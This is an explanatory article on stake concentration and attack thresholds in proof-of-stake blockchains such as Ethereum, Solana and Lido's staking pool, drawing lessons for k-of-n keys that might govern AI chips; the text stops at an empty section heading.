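# Validator concentration and cartels in proof-of-stake networks, and what they suggest about jointly held keys to AI chips

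## What does it take to control a proof-of-stake network?

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no single operator. They add records to it in batches called blocks. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants gain the right to add and approve blocks by locking up some of the network's own currency. Each participant acts through a cryptographic key, a secret number used to sign messages that anyone can check. This splits control of the ledger among many keys, and the networks' designers assume that no small group will gain a decisive share.

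Some proposals for governing AI would put AI chips under keys that several states or bodies hold jointly, so that changing or renewing the rules a chip enforces would require signatures from enough of the holders. Proof-of-stake networks have run a related arrangement for years with large sums at risk, and their history offers some evidence of how such arrangements change over time.

### Who votes, and with whose coins

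Ethereum, which switched to proof of stake in September 2022, is a well-documented case. A *validator* on Ethereum is a participant, identified by a key, that deposits at least 32 ether (ETH, the network's currency) to propose blocks and vote on them. This deposit, called its *stake*, sets the weight of its vote, and the network can destroy the stake if the validator cheats. At the end of September 2026, validators held 43.8 million ETH, or 35.9 percent of all ether, according to figures from the asset manager Bitwise in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026).

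The number of validators is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. One user can run many validators, and one validator can now hold up to 2,048 ETH, according to Ethereum's documentation page *Keys in proof-of-stake Ethereum*. Operators have merged their validators under the higher ceiling, which is why the count fell from nearly 1.1 million to about 881,000 while the total stake reached a record. A single machine can also host thousands of validators, which do not act independently, according to the *Technical Overview* in eth2book, Benjamin Edgington's online handbook to Ethereum. The unit that matters for control is the *controlling party*, meaning the person, company or organisation that actually decides how to use one or more keys.

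Different people can control a validator's coins and its votes. The validator votes with a signing key that has to stay online, while its withdrawal credentials determine where the coins go when it leaves. An owner can therefore leave the voting to a specialist and keep the claim on the coins, an arrangement called *delegation*. Since an upgrade in 2025, the owner of the withdrawal address has also been able to force the validator to exit without the specialist's help, but has no say in how it votes until then.

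Ethereum's protocol has no delegation feature, so companies and developers built one on top. A *staking pool* gathers many owners' coins, often far less than 32 ETH each, and has validators run on their behalf. Most transparent pools give each depositor a *liquid staking token*, a tradable token that represents the deposited coins and the rewards they earn. *Liquid & pooled staking*, another page of the documentation, puts liquid staking at about a third of all staked ether. According to the same page, the protocol pays validators and has no record of token holders, who typically have no vote in the pool's governance either. A pool with a very large number of depositors can therefore have only a few organisations that sign.

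### One round of voting

Ethereum's voting rules follow a design named Gasper, which *Combining GHOST and Casper* (Buterin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2020) sets out in idealised form. Gasper combines a mechanism that picks the current tip of the chain with one that makes older blocks permanent.

The protocol divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make a 6.4-minute epoch. In each slot, it picks one validator at random to propose a block, and a random committee of other validators votes on the block. The protocol reshuffles the committees every epoch so that each validator votes exactly once per epoch. With 43.8 million ETH staked, each slot's committee holds roughly 1.4 million ETH of stake.

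Each vote has two parts. The first part names the block the validator takes to be the tip of the chain. When two branches compete, validators follow the one whose recent votes carry more weight. The second part links an earlier *checkpoint* to the newest one. Checkpoints are normally the first block of each epoch.

During epoch 99, for example, validators vote for a link from checkpoint 98 to checkpoint 99. Once votes for that link add up to two thirds of all stake, checkpoint 99 becomes *justified*. During epoch 100 they vote for a link from 99 to 100. If that link also gets two thirds, checkpoint 100 becomes justified and checkpoint 99 becomes *finalised*, a little under 13 minutes after its proposer published it. Buterin and his co-authors require "more than" two thirds for a link, while *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, the documentation's overview, has "at least" two thirds. With millions of coins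 voting, the difference is negligible.

*Finality* is the point after which nobody can reverse a block without large, provable losses to validators. Those losses come from *slashing*, the destruction of part of a validator's stake for provable misconduct. Three acts qualify, and in each of them a validator contradicts itself in writing:

- proposing two different blocks for the same slot;
- casting two different votes for the same checkpoint epoch;
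- casting one vote whose link "surrounds" the link in another, as a link from 4 to 7 surrounds a link from 5 to 6.

According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a slashed validator with 32 ETH immediately loses only 0.0078125 ETH and begins a 36-day removal from the network. A second penalty, on day 18, grows with the amount of stake slashed at about the same time. Edgington's *Slashing*, in eth2book, gives this loss as min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*), where *B* is the validator's own stake, *S* is all the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after, and *T* is the total stake on the network. Each offender loses about 3 percent of its stake when *S* is 1 percent of *T*, 30 percent when *S* is 10 percent, and all of it when *S* is one third.

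The one-third figure matches the proof that Gasper is safe. Suppose validators finalise two conflicting blocks. Each block needed votes from two thirds of the stake, so validators holding at least one third must have voted on both sides (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). Doing so always breaks a slashing rule. If the two rival links end in the same epoch, those validators voted twice for that epoch, which is the second offence. If the links end in different epochs, suppose checkpoint 5 is final through a link from 5 to 6. A rival chain that leaves out checkpoint 5 has to jump over it with a link such as 4 to 7, and anyone who voted for both links has committed the third offence. Every vote is signed, so anyone can present the evidence. On current figures, the offenders would forfeit at least 14.6 million ETH.

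The guarantee is therefore about the cost of an attack, and it has hardly been tested. Edgington traced every slashing but one to an operator who ran the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps in a misguided attempt to improve uptime. The exception was a proposer that attacked an intermediary in the market for assembling blocks. Pools also weaken the deterrent by typically spreading a slashing loss across all their token holders, so the organisation that signs may lose little of its own money. Some pools require a bond to counter this. Rocket Pool asks its operators to put up 4 ETH of their own per validator.

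### What each share permits

A large staker can gain power over which valid transactions are included, in what order, and whether the chain's history can be changed. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes how these powers increase in steps as the staker's share grows. No share of the stake lets an attacker create ether or empty other people's accounts, because every computer on the network re-executes each transaction and rejects the invalid ones.

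Validators with **more than one third** of the stake can stop finality by not voting, since the rest cannot reach two thirds without them. One third is therefore the *blocking share* of Ethereum's finality rule, the smallest share that can stop an action by withholding consent. The chain goes on adding blocks, but none of them becomes permanent. Not voting is not slashable, because it does not contradict any other vote. Ethereum's remedy is the *inactivity leak*. After four epochs without finality, the protocol starts draining the stake of validators that do not vote with the majority, until the others hold two thirds of what remains.

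Finality returns once the blockers' stake has shrunk to half of everyone else's, so blockers who start with a larger share lose more. If they start with 34 percent, their stake has to shrink only to 33, half of the other 66, and they lose about 3 percent of their deposits. If they start with 40 percent, it has to shrink to 30 and they lose a quarter. If they start with 50 percent, they lose half. The leak has worked at least once, on a test network called Medalla, where fewer than 66 percent of validators were agreeing.

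With 34 percent, an attacker could also try the more drastic attack of finalising two histories at once. It votes on both branches and steers half of the honest validators onto each, so each branch gets 34 + 33 = 67 percent. This requires precise control over when each validator receives messages, and by the proof above the attacker loses its whole stake.

**An attacker with more than one half of the stake** can always outvote the other validators, so its preferred branch is the heaviest. Honest validators follow the heaviest branch under the protocol's rules, so their votes help finalise it. The attacker can exclude transactions, rewrite the last few blocks, and order trades for its own profit. None of the three slashable offences covers leaving out a transaction, so a majority can censor for as long as it likes without the protocol taking any of its stake. This is arguably the most important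 gap in the design, since censorship is the power that a dominant group could use quietly.

An attacker with **two thirds** of the stake can finalise whatever it likes without anyone else's vote, and can replace blocks that were already final. Replacing final blocks requires double votes, which are slashable. But slashing takes effect only when a proposer puts the evidence into a block, and a group that decides which blocks survive can keep that evidence out.

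At that point, the remaining defense is for users, exchanges and honest validators to agree to abandon the attacker's chain, continue from an earlier block and delete the attacker's stake on the new branch. The documentation describes this as a strong deterrent but hard to carry out. Honest users would lose transactions, businesses would have acted on payments that no longer exist, and some of those who had profited would resist.

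Attackers with stakes below these thresholds still have some power, but they depend on luck and timing. In one attack, the proposer for a slot withholds its block and its allies' votes until the next proposer publishes an honest block. The attacker then releases them, which makes its branch look heavier, and the honest block drops out of the chain. Researchers first described this attack with 30 percent of the stake, and later work reduced the requirement to 2 percent and then to a single validator, under idealised conditions. Ethereum's developers responded by giving blocks that arrive on time a temporary bonus worth 40 percent of a committee's votes, which outweighs the 30 percent withheld by an attacker with that share of the stake. An attacker with more than a third of each committee would still win.

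### Computing power in place of stake

Bitcoin uses *proof of work*, as Ethereum did until 2022. Participants called miners use electricity to run computations for the right to add a block, and everyone accepts the chain with the most computation behind it. Computing power takes the place of stake, so whoever has more than half of it can outpace all the other miners together and can reverse recent transactions or shut others out. Doing either is called a *majority attack*, or 51 percent attack, and the term also covers the same abuse of a majority of stake.

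A proof-of-work network has no list of its participants, so there is no way to establish that two thirds of them have agreed, and blocks never become final in Ethereum's sense. They only become less likely to be overtaken as more blocks are added on top. There is therefore no one-third veto over finality, and the threshold for control is one half. A miner who attacks also keeps the machines and can attack again, whereas validators who sign contradictory votes lose their coins and their place in the network.

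The documentation also lists "reduced centralization risk" among the advantages of proof of stake, on the grounds that a validator can run on an ordinary laptop. That is a prediction about who would end up holding the keys, and it can be checked against Ethereum's history since 2022.

### The same arithmetic with a handful of keys

Many systems count signatures instead of stake. In a *k-of-n scheme* there are *n* keys, and an action takes effect when any *k* of them sign. Blocking an action takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, because that leaves only *k* − 1 keys available to sign. In a seven-of-ten scheme, three refusals still leave the seven signatures needed, but a fourth blocks the action.

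The overlap argument from the safety proof also applies to jointly held keys. Any two groups of *k* signers share at least 2*k* − *n* keys, so at least that many holders must sign twice before the scheme can approve two contradictory things.

| Keys needed to act, of 10 | Keys that can block | Keys that must sign both of two conflicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
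| 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Each increase of one in *k* means that misuse takes one more key and obstruction takes one fewer holder. At five of ten, two separate halves could approve opposite actions. At ten of ten, losing a single key blocks every action. A bare k-of-n scheme has no inactivity leak, so if four holders refuse at seven of ten, the action stays blocked until one of them relents or somebody changes the scheme.

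These thresholds count keys, but one party can control several keys. Suppose that one party controls four of the ten, a second controls three, and three others control one each. The first two parties together have the seven keys needed to act, and the first alone has the four needed to block any action. The *Nakamoto coefficient* is the fewest controlling parties whose combined share reaches a stated threshold. Here it is two for acting and one for blocking.

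## How is concentration measured, and how do networks compare?

The Nakamoto coefficient counts controlling parties, but a blockchain records only keys and the stake behind each key.

### Keys and the parties behind them

In 2025, Ethereum raised the maximum stake per validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH, so a company with 204,800 ETH staked could go from 6,400 validators to 100. Its votes would carry the same weight, and the same staff would decide how to cast them. If every operator merged its validators as far as the rules allow, about 21,400 validators would hold all the ether now staked.

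Merging also distorts each party's share of the keys, because some operators have merged validators and others have not. At the end of 2025, each of the 36 main operators in Lido, the largest liquid staking pool on Ethereum, ran 6,967 validators, or 0.71 percent of the network's total (Lido 2026). At 32 ETH per validator, each operator's validators held only about 0.62 percent of the stake.

The number of validators in a network depends on what one counts. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2025) gives Ethereum more than 800,000 validators. The Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the rival network Solana, gave Ethereum 9,961 in April 2025, apparently a count of machines.

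### Three measures

Three common measures of concentration use the shares *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ of the total stake that *n* holders have. The shares add up to 1.

The *Nakamoto coefficient* for a threshold θ is the smallest number of entities whose combined share exceeds θ. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) credits it to Srinivasan and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, and sets the threshold at 51 percent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralisation measures, uses one half and also defines a version for any threshold. Writers on proof of stake usually use one third, the share that can block finality. Two published coefficients for the same network may therefore count the entities needed to exercise different powers.

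The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality, and economists use it mostly for income and wealth. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of holders' shares, divided by the number of holders: *G* = Σ|*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| / *n*, with each pair counted once. *G* is 0 when everyone holds the same amount, and close to 1 when one of many holders has everything.

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated markets are, is the sum of the squared shares, *H* = *s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ². It ranges from 1/*n* when all *n* holders have equal shares to 1 when there is a single holder, so 1/*H* is the number of equal holders that would produce the same value.

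If five holders have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the largest has less than one third and the top two have 55 percent, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2 for thresholds of one third and one half. It is 3 for a threshold of two thirds, because the top three have 75 percent. For the Gini coefficient, the differences between all pairs of holders (four of 0.05, three of 0.10, two of 0.15 and one of 0.20) add up to 1, and dividing by the number of holders gives 0.20. The HHI is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.225, the same as for about 4.4 equal holders.

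The measures can change even when control does not. This can happen when the largest holder splits its 30 percent stake across three keys of 10 percent each and an analyst counts them as three parties. It can also happen when five new keys join with almost no stake.

| | Five holders | Largest holder uses three keys | Five near-empty keys join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto coefficient, one third | 2 | 2 | 2 |
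| Nakamoto coefficient, one half | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Nakamoto coefficient, two thirds | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| HHI | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.225 |

Splitting a holding makes the network look less concentrated on the HHI and on two of the three Nakamoto thresholds. The near-empty keys triple the Gini coefficient, although nobody gains or loses power. Motepalli and Jacobsen point out that a network with a single validator has a Gini coefficient of 0, the value for perfect equality. The Nakamoto coefficient is the easiest to connect to an attack, but as *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* notes, it contains no information about anyone outside the smallest decisive group.

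### Ten smaller networks

Motepalli and Jacobsen used automated daily queries to record the stake of every active validator on ten networks. They chose networks with a market value of at least $300 million where a known set of validators votes and a block needs votes representing two thirds of the stake. Their figures date from 25 October 2024, except those for Celestia and BNB Smart Chain, which date from December 2023.

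The source figures for the Nakamoto coefficient are percentages of validators. This makes Celestia, at 2.9 percent, look four times as concentrated as Injective, at 11.7 percent, although seven validators can block finality on either network. The table converts the percentages into numbers of validators.

| Network | Validators | Enough to block (one third) | Enough to finalise (two thirds) | Gini | HHI |
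|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 105 | 4 | 12 | 0.79 | 0.051 |
| Celestia | 239 | 7 | 27 | 0.80 | 0.026 |
| Cosmos | 200 | 7 | 24 | 0.72 | 0.029 |
| Injective | 60 | 7 | 23 | 0.40 | 0.033 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 57 | 8 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.036 |
| Osmosis | 150 | 10 | 42 | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Axelar | 75 | 12 | 31 | 0.37 | 0.020 |
| Celo | 86 | 12 | 33 | 0.42 | 0.019 |
| Sui | 108 | 17 | 43 | 0.35 | 0.014 |
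| Aptos | 191 | 22 | 52 | 0.55 | 0.011 |

On all ten networks, a small minority of validators can stop finality. The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to the size of that minority. Aptos and BNB Smart Chain both have a Gini coefficient of 0.55, but blocking finality takes 22 validators on Aptos and 8 on BNB Smart Chain. The HHI is low on all ten networks, and Motepalli and Jacobsen conclude that it can hide an oligopoly. Polygon's HHI is 0.051, about what it would be if 20 validators held equal stakes. It would take seven of those validators to pass one third of the stake, but on Polygon it takes only four.

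Motepalli and Jacobsen also checked whether a validator's share of the stake understates its influence. They calculated each validator's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how often a member tips a coalition past a threshold when members join in random order. Its correlation with stake was 0.9988, so stake share is a good enough measure of influence on these networks.

Some networks use stake only to decide who gets a vote. OpenZeppelin's *Technical Risk Assessment on Blockchain Networks* (2026), a comparison of six networks for regulators, describes BNB Smart Chain this way. The chain has 21 active validators, and more than two thirds of them, or 15, must agree to finalise a block, so seven can prevent it by refusing. Tron has 27 elected validators and needs 19 to agree, so nine can prevent it. Both are k-of-n schemes whose members are chosen by coin holders, and a large enough coin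 holder might fill several seats.

The Solana Foundation's April 2025 comparison lists a coefficient of 18 for Sui, close to its 17 six months earlier, and 7 for Sei, which has 40 validators.

OpenZeppelin also estimates that an outsider would need stake worth about $8.7 billion to finalise a fraudulent transaction on Tron, $11.3 billion on BNB Smart Chain, $23.3 billion on Solana and $50.7 billion on Ethereum. Each sum is two thirds of the value staked on that network. These figures apply to an attacker who has to buy the coins. A staking pool already votes with other people's coins, so they are a poor guide to the risk from pools.

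### Changes over time

*Consensus Power Inequality* (Tylinski, Satybaldy and Tasca, 2025) compares five networks from January 2022 to July 2024, a period that includes Ethereum's switch to proof of stake. Its Gini coefficients are reversed, so that 1 means perfect equality. Converted to the usual scale, where 0 means perfect equality, the coefficient was about 0.1 for Hedera, just over 0.6 for Bitcoin from 2023 on, just over 0.85 for Cardano and close to 1 for Algorand. Ethereum's rose from 0.70 to 0.85 after the switch, which appears to contradict the prediction in Ethereum's documentation that proof of stake would reduce the risk of centralisation.

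This comparison is weaker than it looks because the data count different things on each network. They cover 32 nodes on Hedera, 27 mining pools and miners on Bitcoin, and 18,200 addresses on Algorand. Ethereum's list has 44 mining pools and miners before the switch to proof of stake and 100 staking pools and stakers after it. Adding 56 names with almost no stake would by itself raise a Gini coefficient of 0.70 to about 0.87, slightly more than the entire measured increase. Ethereum may well have become more concentrated, but this measurement cannot establish it.

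A snapshot also doesn't show whether small validators can become large ones. Katara and Kumar's *Capital Concentration and Class Immobility in Proof-of-Stake Validator Economies* ranked validators on Celestia, Polygon, Cronos, Dymension and dYdX by rewards earned, divided them into fifths, and tracked movement between the fifths from January 2024 to January 2025. Between 76 and 88 percent of the top fifth stayed there. No more than 4 percent of the bottom fifth rose to the middle fifth or higher, and on Cronos none did. If ranks were random, 20 percent of the top fifth would stay and 60 percent of the bottom fifth would rise that far.

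The paper is self-published and contains errors. It gives Cronos a Gini coefficient of 0.66, but the reward shares it lists for Cronos allow at most about 0.44. Its summary calls the top ten of Cronos's 25 validators the "top 10%". Katara and Kumar have no data on validators that left, so they cannot tell how many small ones quit. Their Gini coefficients for Celestia and Polygon, 0.73 and 0.75, are close to the 0.80 and 0.79 that Motepalli and Jacobsen found for stake, which supports that part of the work. The mobility rates have no such check, but they are what one would expect, since rewards follow stake and large stakes rarely disappear within a year.

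### Solana

Solana is the largest proof-of-stake network after Ethereum in OpenZeppelin's comparison, with about $35 billion staked in March 2026. It had 1,414 validators in late 2024, according to Helius' *Measuring Solana's Decentralization*. That number fell to 1,295 in April 2025 and little more than 800 in March 2026. Its Nakamoto coefficient for one third fell from a peak of 34 in August 2023 to 19 in late 2024, but hardly changed after that. It was 20 in April 2025, and researchers at the asset manager Fidelity put it at roughly 20 for the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026). The coefficient depends almost entirely on the largest validators, so hundreds of smaller ones could leave without affecting it.

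On 21 June 2026, the nineteen largest validators held 33.9 percent of the 427 million SOL (Solana's currency) at stake, according to Validators Solutions' *Solana Validator Decentralization Report*. The staking company Figment led with 3.7 percent, followed by Helius with 3.6, Jupiter with 3.0 and the exchange Binance with 2.9. A validator named "Ledger by Figment" was fifth with 2.1 percent. If Figment controls both, it has 5.8 percent and the coefficient drops to 18. Another validator in the top ten is named "Kraken 2", which suggests that the exchange Kraken runs more than one.

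Helius, one of the two largest operators, named Jito, Coinbase and Mrgn as companies that each run several validators. Because anyone can open more validators anonymously, Helius thinks the true coefficient is probably lower than the published one.

Separate companies can also fail together. EconoTimes reported that a routing failure on 12 August 2026 disconnected about 90 Solana validators for 33 minutes. The network kept producing blocks, but those validators held roughly 29 percent of the stake, about 4.5 percentage points short of the share that would have stopped finality. Without such a fault, stopping finality would take some 20 validators acting together. In October, Fidelity's researchers found about 29 percent of stake on a single internet network, and 63 percent was running one family of software configurations.

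*Defining Decentralization* (2026) makes this a general objection to all three measures, because they describe each holder's share but not the dependencies between holders. The objection seems right for outages. It matters less for deliberate attacks, because a hosting company can switch off a validator but cannot ordinarily vote in its name.

### Why Ethereum's coefficient is 2, 6 or 30

On Ethereum, the published coefficient depends mainly on whether Lido is counted as one party or many. Within hours of the switch to proof of stake in September 2022, critics said that three entities could halt the chain. Researchers at Figment replied that some of these were groups of independent operators and that Lido alone consisted of about 30, according to the crypto news site Blockworks. Figment is now one of Lido's operators.

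Motepalli and Jacobsen treat Lido as one party with 32.7 percent of validators, and so give a coefficient of approximately 1. The exact value would be 2, because 32.7 percent is just short of one third. Lido's own figures imply that it had about a quarter of all stake at the end of 2025, so today it would need one or two other large stakers to block finality.

The Solana Foundation got its figure of 6 in April 2025 by splitting Lido into about 500 operators. Its six parties were SSV with 8.63 percent, Coinbase with 8.01, Binance with 6.48, Ether.fi with 5.9, Kraken with 2.63 and Rocket Pool with 1.53. These total 33.18 percent, just under one third, so the figure should have been 7. More seriously, the Foundation counts SSV, Ether.fi and Rocket Pool as one party each, although they also rely on many operators. Lido runs some of its validators through SSV, so the categories overlap. Quicknode's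 *Validator concentration explained*, a page by a company that sells access to blockchain nodes, gives the highest figure, about 30 independent entities, but does not show how it was calculated.

*From Concept to Measurement* (2025), a survey of blockchain measurement, lists the possible units as nodes, mining pools, staking providers, operators, organisations and beneficial owners, and bases the choice on the purpose of the analysis. For Ethereum, the purposes differ mostly in how quickly the power being measured can be used.

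Operators hold the signing keys, so they are the right unit for measuring anything that could happen within hours or days. This includes how many companies would have to stop voting, by agreement, through an outage or under a court order, to halt finality. The count has to combine all the validators an operator runs across all pools. This matters even within Lido, where three of the 36 main operators also run validators in the pool's section for small stakers, and 35 other operators belong to two sections.

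The pool is the better unit for judging what can happen over weeks or months, because it chooses the operators. Lido's 36 main operators have a Gini coefficient of 0.001 and an HHI of 0.0278, or 1/36, the lowest possible value for 36 operators. But this equality is a result of central control. Lido's token holders vote on how much stake each section of the pool may have, and in late 2025 the pool gave one operator, Pier Two, another 3,200 validators to bring it level with the rest. Those who control the pool could also withhold new stake from operators who displease them. Quicknode adds that a flaw in the pool's software contracts would affect every operator in it.

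Will Shannon, who runs operator policy at Lido, considers Coinbase, Kraken and Binance a greater danger than Lido (Sandmark, *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but he is right that an exchange could act faster. Its management can instruct all its validators at once, whereas Lido would have to persuade or replace dozens of companies.

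Neither count includes the people who own the coins, since they do not direct the votes.

### Matching keys to parties

All these counts depend on matching keys to their controllers. An Ethereum deposit does not require a name, so researchers rely on the labels that data sites attach to known addresses. Tylinski and colleagues found labels for an average of 84.5 percent of the stake between September 2022 and July 2024. The remaining 15.5 percent could belong to thousands of individuals or to a few large holders. A single party with all of it would have nearly half of a blocking share.

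Another approach is to trace where block rewards go. In *Where Does Ethereum Validators' Money Go?*, Aldridge (2026) started from the wallets that receive the rewards and traced transfers among 76,855 wallets. She modelled the transfers as a Markov chain, in which the money's next destination depends only on where it is now, and calculated that nearly all of it would end up in four accounts in the long run. This is weak evidence of common control. The data run from January 2019 to August 2023, and about four fifths of that period predates proof of stake. Aldridge also cites research in which proceeds from crypto finance mostly ended up at exchanges, where many unrelated people cash out, so the four accounts may hold money from many owners.

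Learning that one party controls two keys can lower the Nakamoto coefficient but never raise it. A coefficient that counts each key as a separate party is therefore an upper limit on the number of parties an attack would need. Agreements between separate companies would lower the true number further. Motepalli and Jacobsen leave such agreements out of their calculations because a protocol can do little to detect a cartel among its validators.

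## How quickly did stake concentrate on Ethereum?

Ethereum opened staking on 1 December 2020 but did not depend on stakers until September 2022. Before then, they voted on a separate chain that ran alongside the proof-of-work network. Stakers could not withdraw their deposits until April 2023. The table shows each party's percentage of all staked ether.

| Date | All staked ether, millions | Lido | Coinbase | Binance | Kraken | ether.fi |
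|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 12.6 | 32.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Late 2022 | – | 29.9 | 14.2 | – | 8.4 | – |
| May 2023 | 18.3 | 32.8 | 14.2 | – | – | – |
| April 2025 | – | – | 8.0 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| February 2026 | 37.1 | 23.4 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| June 2026 | 41.5 | 20.7 | – | – | – | – |

The first and last rows use figures from the crypto research firm Four Pillars. The late 2022 row comes from *Autopsy of Ethereum's Post-Merge Reward System* (2023), which counted the blocks each party proposed after the switch to proof of stake. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) counted validators. The April 2025 row comes from the Solana Foundation's comparison, and the February 2026 row from a list of the top 50 stakers in *Your Loss is My Gain* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2026). Blocks, validators and coins gave similar shares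 until 2025, because no validator's vote counted for more than 32 ETH. Gaps of a point or two between rows may still come from differences in method.

### The first two years

Stake was concentrated before Lido became large. Grandjean and colleagues grouped validators by controlling party, using data from the opening to 15 May 2023. Even with each of Lido's operators counted separately, the three largest parties held more than a third of the stake from early 2021 to mid-2022. The largest parties in their data were the exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Kraken and the Swiss company Bitcoin Suisse. Three companies together could therefore have blocked finality within months of the opening, although the chain did not yet carry any payments.

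Lido launched on 18 December 2020. According to Four Pillars, it had about 76,000 ETH in January 2021 and 180,000 a month later. By May 2022 it had 4.1 million ETH, or 32.5 percent of the stake. Its share had grown by an average of almost two percentage points a month over 17 months.

A financial panic in May and June 2022 hardly affected Lido's voting power. A series of failures among crypto funds and lenders forced large holders to sell Lido's token, which fell to about 93 percent of the price of ether. Buyers acquired a claim on the staked ether, but the ether stayed with Lido's validators because nobody could withdraw it.

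The three largest mining pools produced 53.4 percent of Ethereum's blocks before it switched to proof of stake in September 2022, and Lido, Coinbase and Kraken proposed 52.5 percent afterwards. *Autopsy of Ethereum's Post-Merge Reward System* finds that the smallest participants' share rose from 20.9 to 36 percent, and attributes the increase to the lower cost of staking. However, the paper labels this category "Other", and it may include large stakers whose addresses nobody had identified.

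### The argument over one third

On 10 May 2022, Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote on Twitter, "Lido passing 1/3 is a centralization attack on PoS." He explained his reasoning in an essay, *The Risks of LSD* (LSD stands for liquid staking derivatives, another name for liquid staking tokens).

Ryan argued that a pool above one third, one half or two thirds of the stake could earn more than its competitors by coordinating its validators. It could choose which transactions to include, time its blocks for profit, or censor. Higher returns would attract more deposits, which would strengthen the pool's position.

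He thought that this would happen however the pool chose its operators. If holders of the pool's governance token choose them, those holders can order operators to take part and remove any who refuse. A regulator who wanted transactions censored would also know to approach those holders. If a program chooses operators by profitability, operators who manipulate blocks raise the average, and the program eventually expels the honest ones for falling below it.

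Ryan also warned depositors that their own money was at risk, because Ethereum's users might agree to destroy an abusive pool's stake. He recommended that pools limit their own size and that investors avoid any pool with more than 25 percent of staked ether, a limit Lido had already well exceeded.

Lido's defenders answered in June in Shen's article *Lido, the largest Ether staking service, has a centralization problem* (2022). Vasiliy Shapovalov, a Lido developer, said that one purpose of Lido was to stop exchanges from dominating staking. Lido's website listed 21 operators, whereas Kraken, then the second-largest staker, declined to give information about its validators. Will Harborne, founder of the exchange DeversiFi, doubted that a limit on Lido would help other pools. Rocket Pool, the next largest of its kind, had about 182,000 ETH, compared with Lido's 4 million. Alex Svanevik, chief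 executive of the analytics firm Nansen and a member of the organisation that governs Lido, feared that a more centralised or malicious competitor with no limit would overtake a capped Lido. That summer, Lido's token holders voted against a cap.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether Lido's operators would act together. Grandjean and colleagues calculated the results both ways. With Lido counted as one party, two parties could block finality at the time of the switch and three held a majority. With each operator counted separately, it took seven parties to block finality and twenty to hold a majority by May 2023, when Lido's 30 operators together had 32.75 percent. Counts of consecutive blocks, which offer extra opportunities to profit from ordering transactions, differ even more. As one party, Lido had 175 runs of eight or more blocks in a row, the longest of 13. With operators counted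 separately, the whole network had only one run of eight or more.

Two facts weaken the claim that the operators are independent. First, Lido's founding members held a substantial part of the one billion governance tokens it issued at launch. Lido then sold $73 million of tokens in a sale led by the investment firm Paradigm in May 2021, and $70 million to another firm, a16z, in March 2022. A fairly small group could therefore choose and remove operators. Second, Lido's operators overlap with those of other pools. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues, 2024) studied Ethereum's peer-to-peer network and found operators that ran validators for different staking pools on the same machines. If such a machine fails, validators in both pools stop voting.

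Ryan's argument is weaker at one third than at one half. A party with slightly more than a third can stop finality, but the inactivity leak then drains its stake, and it cannot reliably censor or reorder transactions. Its profit from consecutive blocks grows gradually with its share, without a jump at 33.4 percent. Lido's Will Shannon made a similar point to Sandmark in 2026, saying that the worst result of Lido holding more than a third of stake would be a period without finality, which would mainly hurt Lido's own depositors and operators.

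Depositors would therefore probably oppose an attack, but the governance token holders, who control the choice of operators, could lose much less if the deposits fell in value. Ryan's case was also stronger in 2022 than it would be today, because only a pool's operators could order an exit before the 2025 upgrade. The withdrawal address can now order one too, but in a pool that address belongs to the pool's software, not to individual depositors.

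Lido's share peaked at about one third in 2023, and none of these counts puts it clearly above that threshold, so the disagreement remained unresolved.

### How Lido lost share while it grew

Lido's share of staked ETH fell from 32.5 percent in May 2022 to 20.7 percent in June 2026, even though its deposits more than doubled from 4.1 to 8.6 million ETH. Total stake grew faster, from about 12.6 to 41.5 million ETH. Lido received 4.5 million of the 28.9 million ETH added, or 16 percent, about half of what it needed to keep its share. Between February and June 2026, its share fell by almost three points while its deposits fell only from 8.7 to 8.6 million ETH.

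Coinbase's staked ether fell from about 2.6 million in May 2023 to 1.8 million in February 2026, and its share fell from 14.2 to 4.8 percent. The staking company Everstake attributes some of this to large holders moving their coins from the exchange to staking services built for institutions, according to CryptoSlate's *A sudden shift in Ethereum staking is draining billions from exchanges*. Over the period Everstake studied, Binance's staked ether rose from 2.02 to 3.14 million. By February 2026 Binance had 3.4 million and was the largest staker after Lido on Yang and colleagues' list. Kraken's share was lower in 2026 than in 2022, though it seems to have recovered somewhat by April 2025, when it was 2.6 percent.

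Most of the growth in total stake came from ether that nobody had staked before. Stakers held 15.2 percent of all ether in May 2023 (Grandjean and colleagues) and 33 percent in July 2026 (Bitwise, 2026). *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on 10 November, reports 36.32 percent. This growth makes a blocking share more expensive, because one third of the stake rose from about 5 percent of all ether in May 2023 to about 12 percent in November 2026.

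### Funds and corporate treasuries

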